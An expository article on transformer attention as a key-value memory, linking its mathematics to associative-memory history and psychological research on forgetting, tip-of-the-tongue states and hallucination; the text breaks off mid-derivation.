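# Transformer attention as key-value memory: matching, stored content and retrieval failure

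## Attention as a memory lookup

Attention is the operation that carries information from one part of a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. Researchers often describe attention as a memory lookup. In this description, the model computes two vectors (lists of numbers), a key and a value, for each piece of text it reads. At a later position in the text, it computes another vector, a query, and compares it with the keys. The comparison determines how much of each value the model reads out. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, already defines attention this way, as a function that takes a query and a set of key-value pairs and returns a weighted sum of the values.

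Psychology and neuroscience have similar theories. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, treat the key as the address of a memory and the value as its content. They compare the pair to a book's index and its text, because the index helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain what the page explains. Such a lookup needs both a successful match and available content, and either can fail alone. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, predicted that a failed match would resemble forgetting, while a match without the right content would resemble hallucination, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. The prediction depends on what the model compares and reads out, and on the sense in which it "stores" anything.

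### Tokens, layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the original transformer also adds a vector encoding the token's position to each embedding. In the decoder-only design used by GPT-3 and many later models, the vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary,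 and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only route by which information at position 12 can reach position 40.

An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own projection matrices. The first transformer had a residual stream 512 numbers wide and eight heads per attention block, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. Later models have much wider streams (tens of thousands of numbers in the largest, according to Elhage and colleagues), but a single head often works with only 64 or 128. The key and the value at a position are therefore both narrow extracts of what the stream holds there, and they differ because different matrices produce them.

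### One lookup, step by step

Take one head, and let x be the residual stream at some position, written as a row of numbers. The head multiplies x by three matrices whose entries training has fixed:

q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

Every position produces all three vectors. Each position searches with its own query, and its key and value are available to searches from that position and later ones.

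The head then takes the dot product of the query with each available key by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and negative when they point in opposite directions. The head divides every dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues justify this step by noting that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries the typical dot product is about 8 in size. They suspected that scores this large would push the next operation into a region where training signals almost vanish.

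That next operation is the softmax. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that add up to one. These are the attention weights. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero and keeps the model from reading ahead. Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on one line:

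Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Suppose a query's scaled scores against three keys are 3, 1 and 0. (With 64-entry keys, the raw dot products would be 24, 8 and 0.) Suppose also that each value has only two entries.

| Position | Scaled score | e to the score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (1, 0) | (0.844, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.114) |
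| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.042) |
| Total | | 23.81 | 1.000 | | (0.844, 0.156) |

The read-out is (0.844, 0.156), which is mostly the first value with some of the others mixed in. Its second entry combines the contributions from positions 2 and 3, and the read-out does not show that there were two.

The weights depend only on the queries and keys. If we change position 1's value to (0, 1) and the other two values to (1, 0), the weights stay the same but the read-out flips to (0.156, 0.844). Elhage and colleagues point out more generally that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves, and they analyse the two computations as a QK circuit and an OV circuit. Although the two computations are separate, a position's key and value both come from the same residual stream, so anything that alters the stream in an earlier layer can alter both.

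Finally, the head multiplies its read-out by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. The next layer computes its queries from the updated stream, so the result of one lookup can affect the next.

### From correlation matrices to the transformer

The idea is older than the transformer by 45 years. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, proposed to store pairs of vectors, a key and the data belonging to it, by superimposing them all in one matrix. To write a pair, the memory multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the data vector and adds the resulting grid of products (the outer product) to what the matrix already holds. In the notation used above, after N pairs the matrix is

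M = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + … + k_Nᵀv_N

To read, one multiplies a query by the matrix. Because q times k₁ᵀ is a single number, the dot product of the two, the result can be rearranged:

qM = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·k_N)v_N

The right-hand side, the "dual form" of the memory, lists the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The left-hand side holds the same items in a fixed-size matrix, where no individual item is visible. Both sides always give the same output, so such a matrix is an attention mechanism even if nobody designed it as one.

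The dual form also shows how such a memory fails. If the first key is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), the query (1, 0) returns v₁ exactly. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but is not orthogonal to the first, the same query returns v₁ + 0.6v₂. Kohonen called this crosstalk and showed that recall is perfect when all the keys are orthogonal. Keys with d entries can point in at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a matrix memory that keeps storing pairs must eventually return mixtures.

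Kohonen's memory did not learn its keys or data, which had to be supplied. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber built networks in which one part learned, by gradient descent, which keys and values to write into the fast-changing weights of another. He later co-wrote *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), which recounts this history and argues that learned keys and values distinguish those networks from the earlier associative memories.

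The terms "key" and "value" became common in question answering. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) at Facebook AI Research built a system that answered questions about films. It scored a question against stored keys, applied a softmax, read out a weighted sum of values, combined the result with the question and searched again. For the database entry "Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott", the key was the film and the relation, and the value was the director. For ordinary text, they tried using a window of words as the key and only its centre word as the value. They reasoned that a key should resemble the question and a value the answer, and that a question seldom resembles its answer.

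In their tests, an otherwise similar memory network that had to use one vector as both key and value answered 78.5% of questions correctly from the database, while the key-value version answered 93.9%. The key-value version also did better with Wikipedia articles as the source, answering 76.2% correctly compared with 69.9%. These results come from a single domain, and the researchers designed the keys and values by hand to suit it.

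The 2017 transformer kept the same addressing and reading steps but replaced the hand design with learned matrices, W_K and W_V. The model searches a store of its own intermediate vectors, with one key and one value for every token in every head of every layer.

### What the softmax changes

Schlag and colleagues show that attention without the softmax is an outer-product memory of the type Kohonen described in 1972, except that its keys and values are learned. The softmax therefore accounts for most of the difference between a transformer's lookup and Kohonen's memory.

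The softmax sharpens the choice. In the linear memory, scores of 3 and 1 give the first item three times the influence of the second. The softmax gives it about 7.4 times the influence, because the ratio depends on the difference between the scores, and e² is about 7.4. Doubling all the scores to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the linear ratio at three to one, but the softmax weights become 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. Gershman and colleagues call any function in this role a separation operator, since it pushes similar memories apart. The most extreme such function would return only the best match. They note that this is ideal when there is no noise, but with noise, a small disturbance in the scores can swap one memory for another entirely. The softmax lies between the linear memory and this extreme, and how close it comes to a clean selection depends on how far the best score is above the rest.

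The softmax also forces the weights to add up to one, so a head can return roughly zero only when the values it weights are close to zero or cancel each other out. When the query is orthogonal to every key, all scores are zero and a linear memory returns zero, but a softmax head gives each of the three items in the example a weight of one third and returns (0.333, 0.667). After a failed match, the head therefore still adds some mixture of values to the residual stream, and later layers receive it like any other input.

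The exponential prevents the rearrangement that collapses a list of pairs into one matrix of fixed size, so a standard transformer has to store every key and every value separately. Schlag and colleagues describe it as appending pairs that never change afterwards. The store grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. Several groups have therefore developed "linear" transformers, which return to the fixed matrix and its limited capacity. The standard design uses a lot of memory, but new pairs cannot blur old ones in storage. Items can still interfere with one another during reading, when several keys score well against the same query.

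### Addressing by content

A program reads ordinary computer memory by supplying the address of a storage cell and getting back whatever the cell holds. A content-addressable memory instead finds an item from a cue that resembles it. Kohonen described a version in which each pattern serves as its own key, so part of a pattern can retrieve the whole. In his simulation of a grid of 140 points and 4,000 randomly connected memory elements, cues that correlated strongly with a stored pattern retrieved most of it.

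Such a memory is auto-associative, meaning it links a pattern to itself. The best-known example is the Hopfield network, which matches a cue directly against the stored patterns. Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, compare a modern Hopfield network with a variant that stores key-value pairs. The auto-associative network returns the same vectors it compares with the cue, and it can feed its output back in as a better cue until it settles on a stored pattern. The variant compares a query with keys and returns values, which is the same computation as transformer attention. It runs only once because its output has no path back to its input.

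The difference matters for the account of failure that Dinh and colleagues propose. An auto-associative memory returns the same content that the cue matched, so a good match is unlikely to come with the wrong content. With separate keys and values, the cue need not resemble the answer, as in "director of Blade Runner" and "Ridley Scott", which have no words in common. This freedom made Miller's system better at its task, but it also means that even a perfect match does not guarantee anything about the value's content.

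The literature applies the word "content-addressable" to both designs, which can be confusing. Gershman and colleagues associate it with models like Hopfield's, in which the stored patterns are the addresses. Dinh and colleagues also use it for attention, as does Dhayalkar's *Attention as Binding* (2026), which describes each row of K as an address and the matching row of V as content. The wider usage is defensible because the model computes a token's key from the contents of the residual stream at that position, not from a slot number. But the key is extracted for matching and may leave out most of the information in the value.

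### Stored in the prompt, stored in the weights

So far, "stored" has referred to the keys and values that the model computes from the text in front of it, which exist only for that text. During generation, the software keeps them in a key-value cache, so each new token adds one key and one value per head, and the model doesn't have to recompute the old ones. Bhandarkar and McClelland compare the cache to a row of slots, one for each past token, and note that current systems maintain thousands or even millions of them. If a prompt contains the sentence "Anna's locker code is 4172" and later asks for the code, the model has to retrieve it from these slots, since it could not have learned the code anywhere else.

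The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the answer, "Paris". A model that completes it correctly draws on parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights during training. These weights are the same for every prompt.

Researchers have extended the key-value reading to this second memory too, chiefly through the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a block (leaving out constant terms) as

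FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

and set it beside softmax(xKᵀ)V, the standard form of a key-value memory. The formulas differ only in the function applied to the scores. In the feed-forward block f is typically a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the weights need not add up to one. The letters conceal a larger difference from attention. Here K and V are trained parameters, fixed before the model sees any prompt, and the residual stream x itself serves as the query.

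To find out what such keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 feed-forward keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes"; in the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television series. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest fragment in up to 3.5% of cases. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values do not rank that word first.

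A layer's output is mostly a blend of contributions from many cells. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of the examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual cell in it. Describing each cell as holding one fact therefore oversimplifies these results.

This reading remains in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives essentially the same formula and describes the feed-forward block as a module for retrieving knowledge. But it calls the activations "keys", while Geva and colleagues use that term for the weight vectors that produce the activations.

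A more general result covers every linear layer trained by gradient descent, including those that produce queries, keys and values. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, note that each training step adds the outer product of an input and an error signal to the weight matrix. The trained matrix is therefore its starting value plus a sum of these products. In the equivalent dual form, the layer's output is the untrained layer's output plus an attention read-out whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are the error signals. In this sense, they write, the layer keeps all its training inputs and error signals, and only retrieval limits what it can use.

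The equivalence is exact, but the values in this memory are corrections to the layer's output, not statements of fact. The decomposition is also not unique, as the three point out, so it does not establish that the weights hold a separate, readable record of each thing the model has read.

The two memories are also connected. Feed-forward blocks write into the residual stream, and the next layer computes its keys and values from that stream, so the value at the token "France" may contain information about France that is not in the prompt. Irie and colleagues describe attention as retrieval on two levels, first from the training data through the projection matrices and then from the prompt through the softmax. The first limits the second, because if a head's trained W_K discards some feature of a token, no query in that head can match on that feature, even when it is explicit in the prompt.

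## Two stages of retrieval and the failures they predict

People can also fail to retrieve information they have stored. Someone who can't produce a name often recognises it as soon as they hear it. Gershman and colleagues base a theory of human memory on this difference between storing information and retrieving it. They claim that forgetting is mostly failed retrieval, that the brain represents keys and values differently, and that people can recall values but not keys. Dinh and colleagues applied the theory to language models. Their prediction about forgetting and hallucination requires each psychological label to fit what an attention head would return.

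### Forgetting as failed retrieval

Gershman and colleagues make a strong version of the first claim, that the brain stores memories indelibly and retrieval fails because other memories interfere. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew the underlying distinction in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They called information available if it is still stored in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

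They played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each category's name came before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and the students had to remember only the words. Half the students then wrote down what they remembered on numbered blank lines, while the other half used a sheet with the category names printed on it. Both groups had learned the same lists in the same way, so any difference had to arise at recall. Students recalled more words with the category names for all nine lists, though the difference was not significant for one of them. The names helped most when 48 words came from 48 categories. Students recalled about 35 of those words with the names and about 16 without them.

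Category names might also help people guess. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this for a 24-word list on which the names had helped relatively little. Students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them. Published word-association norms suggested that if these extra words were guesses, only 0.16 of a word would be correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words. When the students without cues later received the category names, they recalled more words from eight of the nine lists. They had failed to produce these words minutes earlier, so the information must have been in memory.

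The category names helped students reach a category but didn't help them recall the words within it. Once students had recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled 2.32 words from it on average, whether or not they were given its name.

Even with cues, students missed about 13 of the 48 words on the list where cues helped most, and Tulving and Pearlstone say their results do not rule out decay or erasure. The experiment shows that some forgetting is failed retrieval, but Gershman and colleagues claim more than that. They also cite experiments by Richard Shiffrin in which people had to recall the list before the one they had just heard. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the newer one. If new words had pushed old ones out of storage, a longer new list should have made recall worse.

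Berens and colleagues tested memory for the locations of words. Over time, people became less likely to recall a location at all, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before. This result relies on a model of errors, which *Investigating effects of divided attention at test on memory accessibility and precision* explains. The model assumes that some answers cluster around the true location and the rest are random guesses made when memory failed completely. Other models of memory do not make this assumption.

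Early psychologists assumed that people forget because memories decay, and later ones blamed interference from similar material, as Raz Groman and Sadeh (2025) recount in *The effects of delay on objective memory*. Gershman and colleagues say only that there is no decisive evidence of permanent loss, which is weaker than saying that stored memories are never erased. That stronger claim fits a transformer's key-value cache better than it fits the brain, unless the software discards part of the cache.

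To illustrate forgetting without loss, Gershman and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units on two tasks in succession. They first taught it to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and it reached about 99% accuracy on new images. They then taught it to tell T-shirts from trousers, without showing it any more digits. It reached about 95% accuracy on the clothes, but its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%. Choosing at random among its four outputs would have scored 25%, so the network was presumably labelling most of the digits as clothes.

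This network has no attention. Its keys and values are the inputs and error signals in the dual form of a trained layer, so the researchers could sort the contents of each weight matrix by task:

W = W₀ + βM₁ + M₂

Here W₀ is the untrained matrix, M₁ is the sum of the key-value products from the digit training, and M₂ is the same sum from the clothing training. Setting β = 1 gives the network as trained. When the researchers raised β, the network could classify digits again without retraining. They compare this to experiments in which neuroscientists restored memories in amnesic animals by artificially reactivating the cells involved.

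The recovery supports the view that lost performance need not mean lost information, but it doesn't identify which stage failed. As Gershman and colleagues note, amplifying the keys in this model is equivalent to amplifying the values, so the simulation cannot distinguish a weak match from weak content. In softmax attention, the two changes have different effects. In the earlier example, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 and values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), doubling the first key raises its score to 6 and gives a read-out of (0.991, 0.009), so the selection is cleaner. Doubling the first value instead leaves the weights unchanged and gives (1.688, 0.156), so the selection is the same but the signal is stronger.

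The recovery also relied on a record of which training steps belonged to which task. The final weights do not contain this record, so they would not have been enough on their own.

### Different representations for keys and values

Gershman and colleagues argue that keys should be easy to tell apart, while values should be faithful to what they record. For example, two lunches in the same café have almost everything in common. Accurate values have to preserve that overlap, but keys that retrieve one lunch and not the other should exaggerate the few differences. A memory that uses the same vector as key and value has to compromise between distinctness and accuracy.

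They propose that the brain avoids the compromise by keeping keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. Some of their evidence comes from how hippocampal activity changes with learning. Chanales and colleagues studied people learning routes that partly overlapped. The hippocampal patterns for the overlapping locations gradually moved apart, until they were less alike than the patterns for dissimilar places. People who showed a stronger effect were also better at telling the routes apart. This separation might be expected if the hippocampus holds a good index to the places, but not if it holds a faithful record of them.

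Brain damage provides evidence that stored content and the ability to address it can fail separately. Winocur and colleagues trained rats to expect a shock in one setting. A day later the rats froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different setting. Briefly returning them to the original setting restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. On the key-value reading, the rats with damage had kept the content but lost the ability to address it precisely. Semantic dementia shows roughly the opposite pattern. As parts of the neocortex degenerate, patients lose much of their knowledge of what things mean, but their recognition memory for recent experiences remains relatively intact.

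These findings fit the proposal but do not rule out other explanations, and Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw to the brain "speculative". They also predict that the separation between hippocampal patterns should be reversible, which nobody had yet tested.

Another simulation shows that the division of labour can arise from training. This one does use softmax attention, though only in two dimensions. The researchers placed keys and values at random points in the plane and assigned each key-value pair at random to one of two classes. They used each key in turn as the query and trained the model to return the target for its class, (0, 1) or (1, 0). After training, the keys of the two classes had moved into opposite quadrants, where dot products separate them sharply, and the values had moved to the targets. A version with three classes gave a similar result.

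Training pushed the values directly toward the targets, so it is unsurprising that they ended up there. The positions of the keys are more informative because no target specified them. The keys spread apart because this made the selection cleaner. But every query was an exact copy of a stored key, so the model never had to work from a partial or misleading cue, as people and language models usually do.

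### Recall of values but not keys

Gershman and colleagues also claim that people use keys to find memories but cannot state any aspect of a key. Their main evidence comes from people who know that they know something but can't produce it.

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person can't recall a word but feels sure of knowing it and close to remembering it. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, produced several hundred such states in the laboratory by reading out definitions of rare words, such as "a flat-bottomed wooden boat" for "sampan". They asked people who were stuck what they could say about the missing word. Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, estimates that people have the experience about once a week in everyday life.

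A related judgment, the feeling of knowing, is a person's estimate of whether they would recognise an answer that they can't recall. These estimates predict later recognition better than chance, though far from perfectly. Lynne Reder found that people took less time to say whether they could answer a trivia question than to answer it. Other researchers found that making the words of a question more familiar increased the feeling of knowing but not recall. Gershman and colleagues explain these findings by proposing that the match between query and key can itself produce the feeling, before any value is retrieved.

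Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues against this type of explanation, which he compares to a computer's file directory, where one can check whether a file exists without opening it. In his model, people try to retrieve the answer, and the attempt brings up fragments, associations and related facts. The more of these come to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. False fragments strengthen the feeling as much as true ones, so when retrieval goes wrong, the feeling does too. He concludes that his experiments challenge the idea that people have privileged access to a separate monitor.

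Partial recall makes it hard to decide between the two accounts. Brown and McNeill's participants knew some of the missing word's letters, how many syllables it had and where the stress fell. If those details belong to the value, some of the value has already been retrieved, as Koriat's account would suggest. If they belong to the key, people can report part of a key after all. Gershman and colleagues allow that the same information may be present in both, which protects their claim but makes it difficult to test.

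The findings on partial recall are disputed. *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* describes a modified version of the experiment in which people could often identify parts of a word even after saying they didn't know it. More recently, *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* cites newer work as evidence that partial recall plays little role in causing the tip-of-the-tongue feeling.

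Whichever account is right about people, an attention head cannot match a key without also retrieving its value. Its output also doesn't indicate how strong the match was, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 produce exactly the same weights as scores of −7, −9 and −10, so a query that matches every key badly can return the same mixture of values as one that matches a key well. Later layers might learn to detect an unreliable read-out in some other way, but the head gives them no direct equivalent of a feeling of knowing.

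### Four combinations of match and content

Dinh and colleagues start from the encoding specificity principle, which Tulving and Donald Thomson published in 1973. According to this principle, retrieval succeeds to the extent that the cues at recall overlap with those present when the person stored the memory. In the word-list experiment, the category names were such cues because the students had heard them along with the words. Dinh and colleagues treat the query as carrying these cues and the key as the index they have to match.

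They then distinguish three cases. When the content is stored, the model recalls it correctly if the match works, while a failed match results in ordinary forgetting or a tip-of-the-tongue state. They found no established label for a match without stored content, but conjectured "intuitively" that it represents hallucination, in which the model produces incorrect content.

The two groups disagree about the tip-of-the-tongue experience. Dinh and colleagues explain it as a failed match, and Gershman and colleagues as a match that succeeds without retrieving the value. Tulving and Pearlstone's two levels might reconcile these explanations, since a person could reach the right group of memories and then fail to find the item within it. But neither paper proposes this, and until the disagreement is resolved, the experience is poor evidence that a match can succeed without retrieving the value.

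Dinh and colleagues leave out the fourth combination, in which there is neither a match nor any content. This is common, since people often ask a model about things their prompt never mentioned, and it is an obvious place to look for hallucination. The correct response is to say that the information isn't there.

The three-item example can represent each combination. Position 1 holds the target. The first entry of the read-out stands for the right answer, and the second stands for a different answer, which positions 2 and 3 both hold. Wrong content has its own row because it gives a very different result from absent content.

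| Match | Content at the target | Label used by Dinh and colleagues | Change to the example | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Present | Successful retrieval | None | (0.844, 0.156) |
| Fails | Present | Forgetting or tip of the tongue | All scores equal | (0.333, 0.667) |
| Succeeds | Absent | Hallucination (conjecture) | First value set to (0, 0) | (0, 0.156) |
| Succeeds | Wrong | Hallucination (conjecture) | First value set to (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
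| Fails | Absent | None | All scores equal, first value set to (0, 0) | (0, 0.667) |

### From absent content to a wrong answer

When the target's value is zero, the head still gives the target 84.4% of its attention but retrieves nothing from it. The head's output contains only 0.156 of the other answer, the same amount as when retrieval succeeds, so the failure adds no evidence for the wrong answer. The head adds little to the residual stream, and the next word depends mostly on what other heads and the feed-forward blocks contribute.

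Replacing the target's value with (0, 1) has a much larger effect. The wrong answer now has a strength of 1, more than the 0.844 that the right answer had in a successful retrieval. The attention weights are identical in both cases, so the problem can't be detected from them. This looks much more like hallucination than the weak signal does. Dinh and colleagues define their third case by the absence of content but describe its result as incorrect content, so their conjecture needs a further step in which a missing value becomes a specific false one. Their experiment doesn't test that step, because it swaps values between prompts, which supplies wrong content but leaves no position empty.

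Semantic dementia is the closest thing to absent content in the human evidence that Gershman and colleagues review. They describe episodic memories without semantic content as "essentially empty vessels". This loss of knowledge is not by itself a reason to expect invented answers.

Absence can lead to error when the rest of the system fills the gap. *MemGuard* (2026) describes this for language models that consult an external store of notes about a user. If someone asks for the user's blood type and the store doesn't contain it, the search may still return a note about a recent health check because the topic is similar, and the model may then answer "O+". The paper calls this a false-positive retrieval, in which the model treats a high search score as factual support. In another category, the model adds invented details to loosely related evidence when it should have abstained. In both categories,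 the stored notes can be accurate, and the false detail comes from the model that reads them. Such a store is searched as text, not through attention, so the example illustrates how absence can lead to error but doesn't show that attention heads fail in the same way.

The softmax can also produce a wrong answer at full strength when the prompt never mentions the target, a case that Dinh and colleagues omit. In the table's last row, the target still has a position, although it is empty. Without that position, the weights on the remaining two must add up to one. With scores of 1 and 0, those weights are 0.731 and 0.269. Both positions hold (0, 1), so the read-out is again (0, 1), the same as if the target had held the wrong content. If the two values differed, the head would return a mixture.

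Researchers can count absent and wrong content separately when they control how a memory stores its facts. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) does this for Skim, a system that keeps facts from a conversation in parameters and leaves the language model itself frozen. The paper traces 59 failures across five models on a set of 32 facts. In 22 failures, the right answer never became a candidate for storage. In another 22, the system stored a rival phrase from the same turn of the conversation instead. In the remaining 15, the system addressed the correct value, but the model failed to turn it into a proper answer. None of the failures came from retrieving the wrong fact for a question.

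Yi-1.5 had 2 failures from absent content and 7 from wrong content, whereas Llama-3 had 7 and 3. The researchers tried thirteen types of intervention on the wrongly stored phrases, including reshaping the keys and allowing more of them, but none corrected the value. A separate content stage would predict this, since better matching cannot repair stored content. But the 15 failures during generation fit neither stage, because they occurred after both had succeeded.

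A failed match can produce a definite wrong answer too. In the example, two of the three positions hold the wrong answer, so equal scores return twice as much of it as of the right one. *State Space Attention* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models trained to look up values by key. Saved versions of the models that had not learned the task often still produced one of the candidate values, but which one did not depend on the key in the question. Under Dinh and colleagues' scheme this is forgetting, because the content was there but the match failed. It looks like hallucination to anyone who sees only the answer, because the answer is a plausible value in the right format.

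People make comparable errors. In *Forgetting What Was Where*, Pertzov, Dong and colleagues (2012) asked participants to move objects on a touchscreen back to where they had seen them. Misplaced objects tended to end up near the former locations of other objects, not at random points. The participants remembered the objects and the locations but not which belonged together. In key-value terms, an object might have matched another object's key, or its own key might have led to the wrong location, and both errors would leave the object in the same place.

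Koriat describes a similar problem with the way researchers study the feeling of knowing. When asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain, one person answers "Andorra" and another "Liechtenstein". Experimenters typically accept the first answer and move on, but they treat the second as a failure of retrieval and ask how likely the person is to know the right name. Yet the second person may not have experienced any failure, because a wrong answer that comes to mind easily can feel like a right one.

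The wording of an error is therefore weak evidence about the stage that caused it. A model that gives the wrong locker code may have attended to the wrong sentence, or attended to the right one and read out something false. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure or change the matching and the content separately inside the model.

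## How a query selects among stored keys

A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both. Let x_i be the stream at the position that searches and x_j the stream at a position it can search, both written as rows. Before the division by √d, the score is

q·k = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

The attention score is a bilinear form. It is linear in each of the two residual stream vectors, so doubling either one doubles the score. Elhage and colleagues treat the product W_QW_Kᵀ as a single matrix, the core of the QK circuit. In the original transformer, multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and adjusting W_K to compensate would change the keys without changing any scores, so a key has meaning only in relation to the queries it is compared with.

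### What a low-rank match leaves out

In the first transformer, W_QW_Kᵀ was a 512 × 512 matrix with rank at most 64, because each query and key had only 64 entries. At least 448 of the 512 independent directions in x_j therefore did not affect a head's score, though another head may be able to distinguish positions that differ only in those directions. If the residual stream has 10,000 entries and each key has 128, a head compares positions along little more than 1% of the directions.

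The query-key matrix need not be symmetric, so a position's query can match content quite different from what its own key contains. The key can also include information that the position's own token does not contain. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This requires the key at each position to include the identity of the previous token, which an earlier head has to supply. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* calls this QK-composition. A failed match in one layer may therefore have started as a failed read-out in an earlier one.

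A low rank also leaves keys less room to differ. Suppose keys had only two entries, and 1,000 of them, each of length 10, lay evenly spaced around a circle. A query identical to one key would score 100 on that key and 99.998 on each of its neighbours. The right key would still score highest, but a softmax would give its neighbours almost the same weight. Sixty-four dimensions offer far more room, but it is still limited. A trained model also has limits other than width. Vural, Bietti and colleagues, in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed a one-layer transformer that had to find an informative token in a sequence. Its storage capacity depended jointly on embedding width, the number of training examples and sequence length.

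### Position inside the score

A head could in principle learn to ignore the position vectors of the original transformer. Many later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts directly on the queries and keys. It groups their entries into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, ranging from fast to very slow.

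When a query at position i meets a key at position j, only the difference between the two rotations remains. If a pair has length a in the query and b in the key, with an angle φ between them before rotation, it contributes

ab cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

to the dot product, where θ is the pair's rotation per token. The full score adds up these contributions. In the bilinear form, a rotation that depends on distance now stands between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so the same two streams can produce different scores at different distances.

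When a pair points the same way in the query and the key, φ is zero. If such a pair turns by 1 radian per token, its contribution falls to 54% of the maximum at a distance of one token and to −99% at three. If it turns by 0.001 radians per token, its contribution hardly changes over a few tokens and falls to 54% only at a distance of 1,000. A head can therefore match mostly by content if it relies on slow pairs, but never purely by content, because every pair turns eventually.

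*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes a tension between preserving how a head matches content and distinguishing positions. Slowly rotating pairs change so little from one token to the next that a head may be unable to distinguish neighbours, which hurts tasks that ask for the item just before or after a target. Faster rotation weakens the match over long distances. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that a head's tendency to score similar tokens above random ones weakens with distance, and derives a minimum value of the "base", the constant that sets the rotation speeds, for each context length. A model with an unsuitable base can still predict ordinary text well even when it cannot retrieve information from far back.

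*State Space Attention* tested a transformer with 400 million parameters, pretrained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.73 at that length and 22.28 at about 8,000 tokens. When the researchers made every key more than 2,032 tokens back appear to be exactly 2,032 tokens back, perplexity on the long texts fell to 18.77. The text and weights were unchanged, so the unfamiliar distances must have caused the higher perplexity. The experiment measured prediction in general, not the retrieval of a particular item.

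In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour certain positions in retrieval. Their prompts repeated one "anchor" token several times with random tokens in between, and ended with the anchor. They measured how much probability each model gave to the tokens that had followed the earlier anchors. Averaging over 5,000 random prompts removed any link between particular tokens and particular positions, so matching on content alone should have given these tokens equal probability on average. Instead, Mistral favoured the tokens after later anchors, while Gemma's preference moved from the middle of the prompt towards the end as the number of repetitions grew. Rotary encoding can't be the only reason, because state-space models, which carry a running state instead of a list of keys, had comparable biases, with Falcon-Mamba favouring the beginning.

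### How far ahead the target must be

The lead that a target needs depends on the number of its rivals. Suppose that one head compares a query with N keys. The target scores s, and each of the other N − 1 keys scores s − Δ, where Δ is the margin. The target's weight is then

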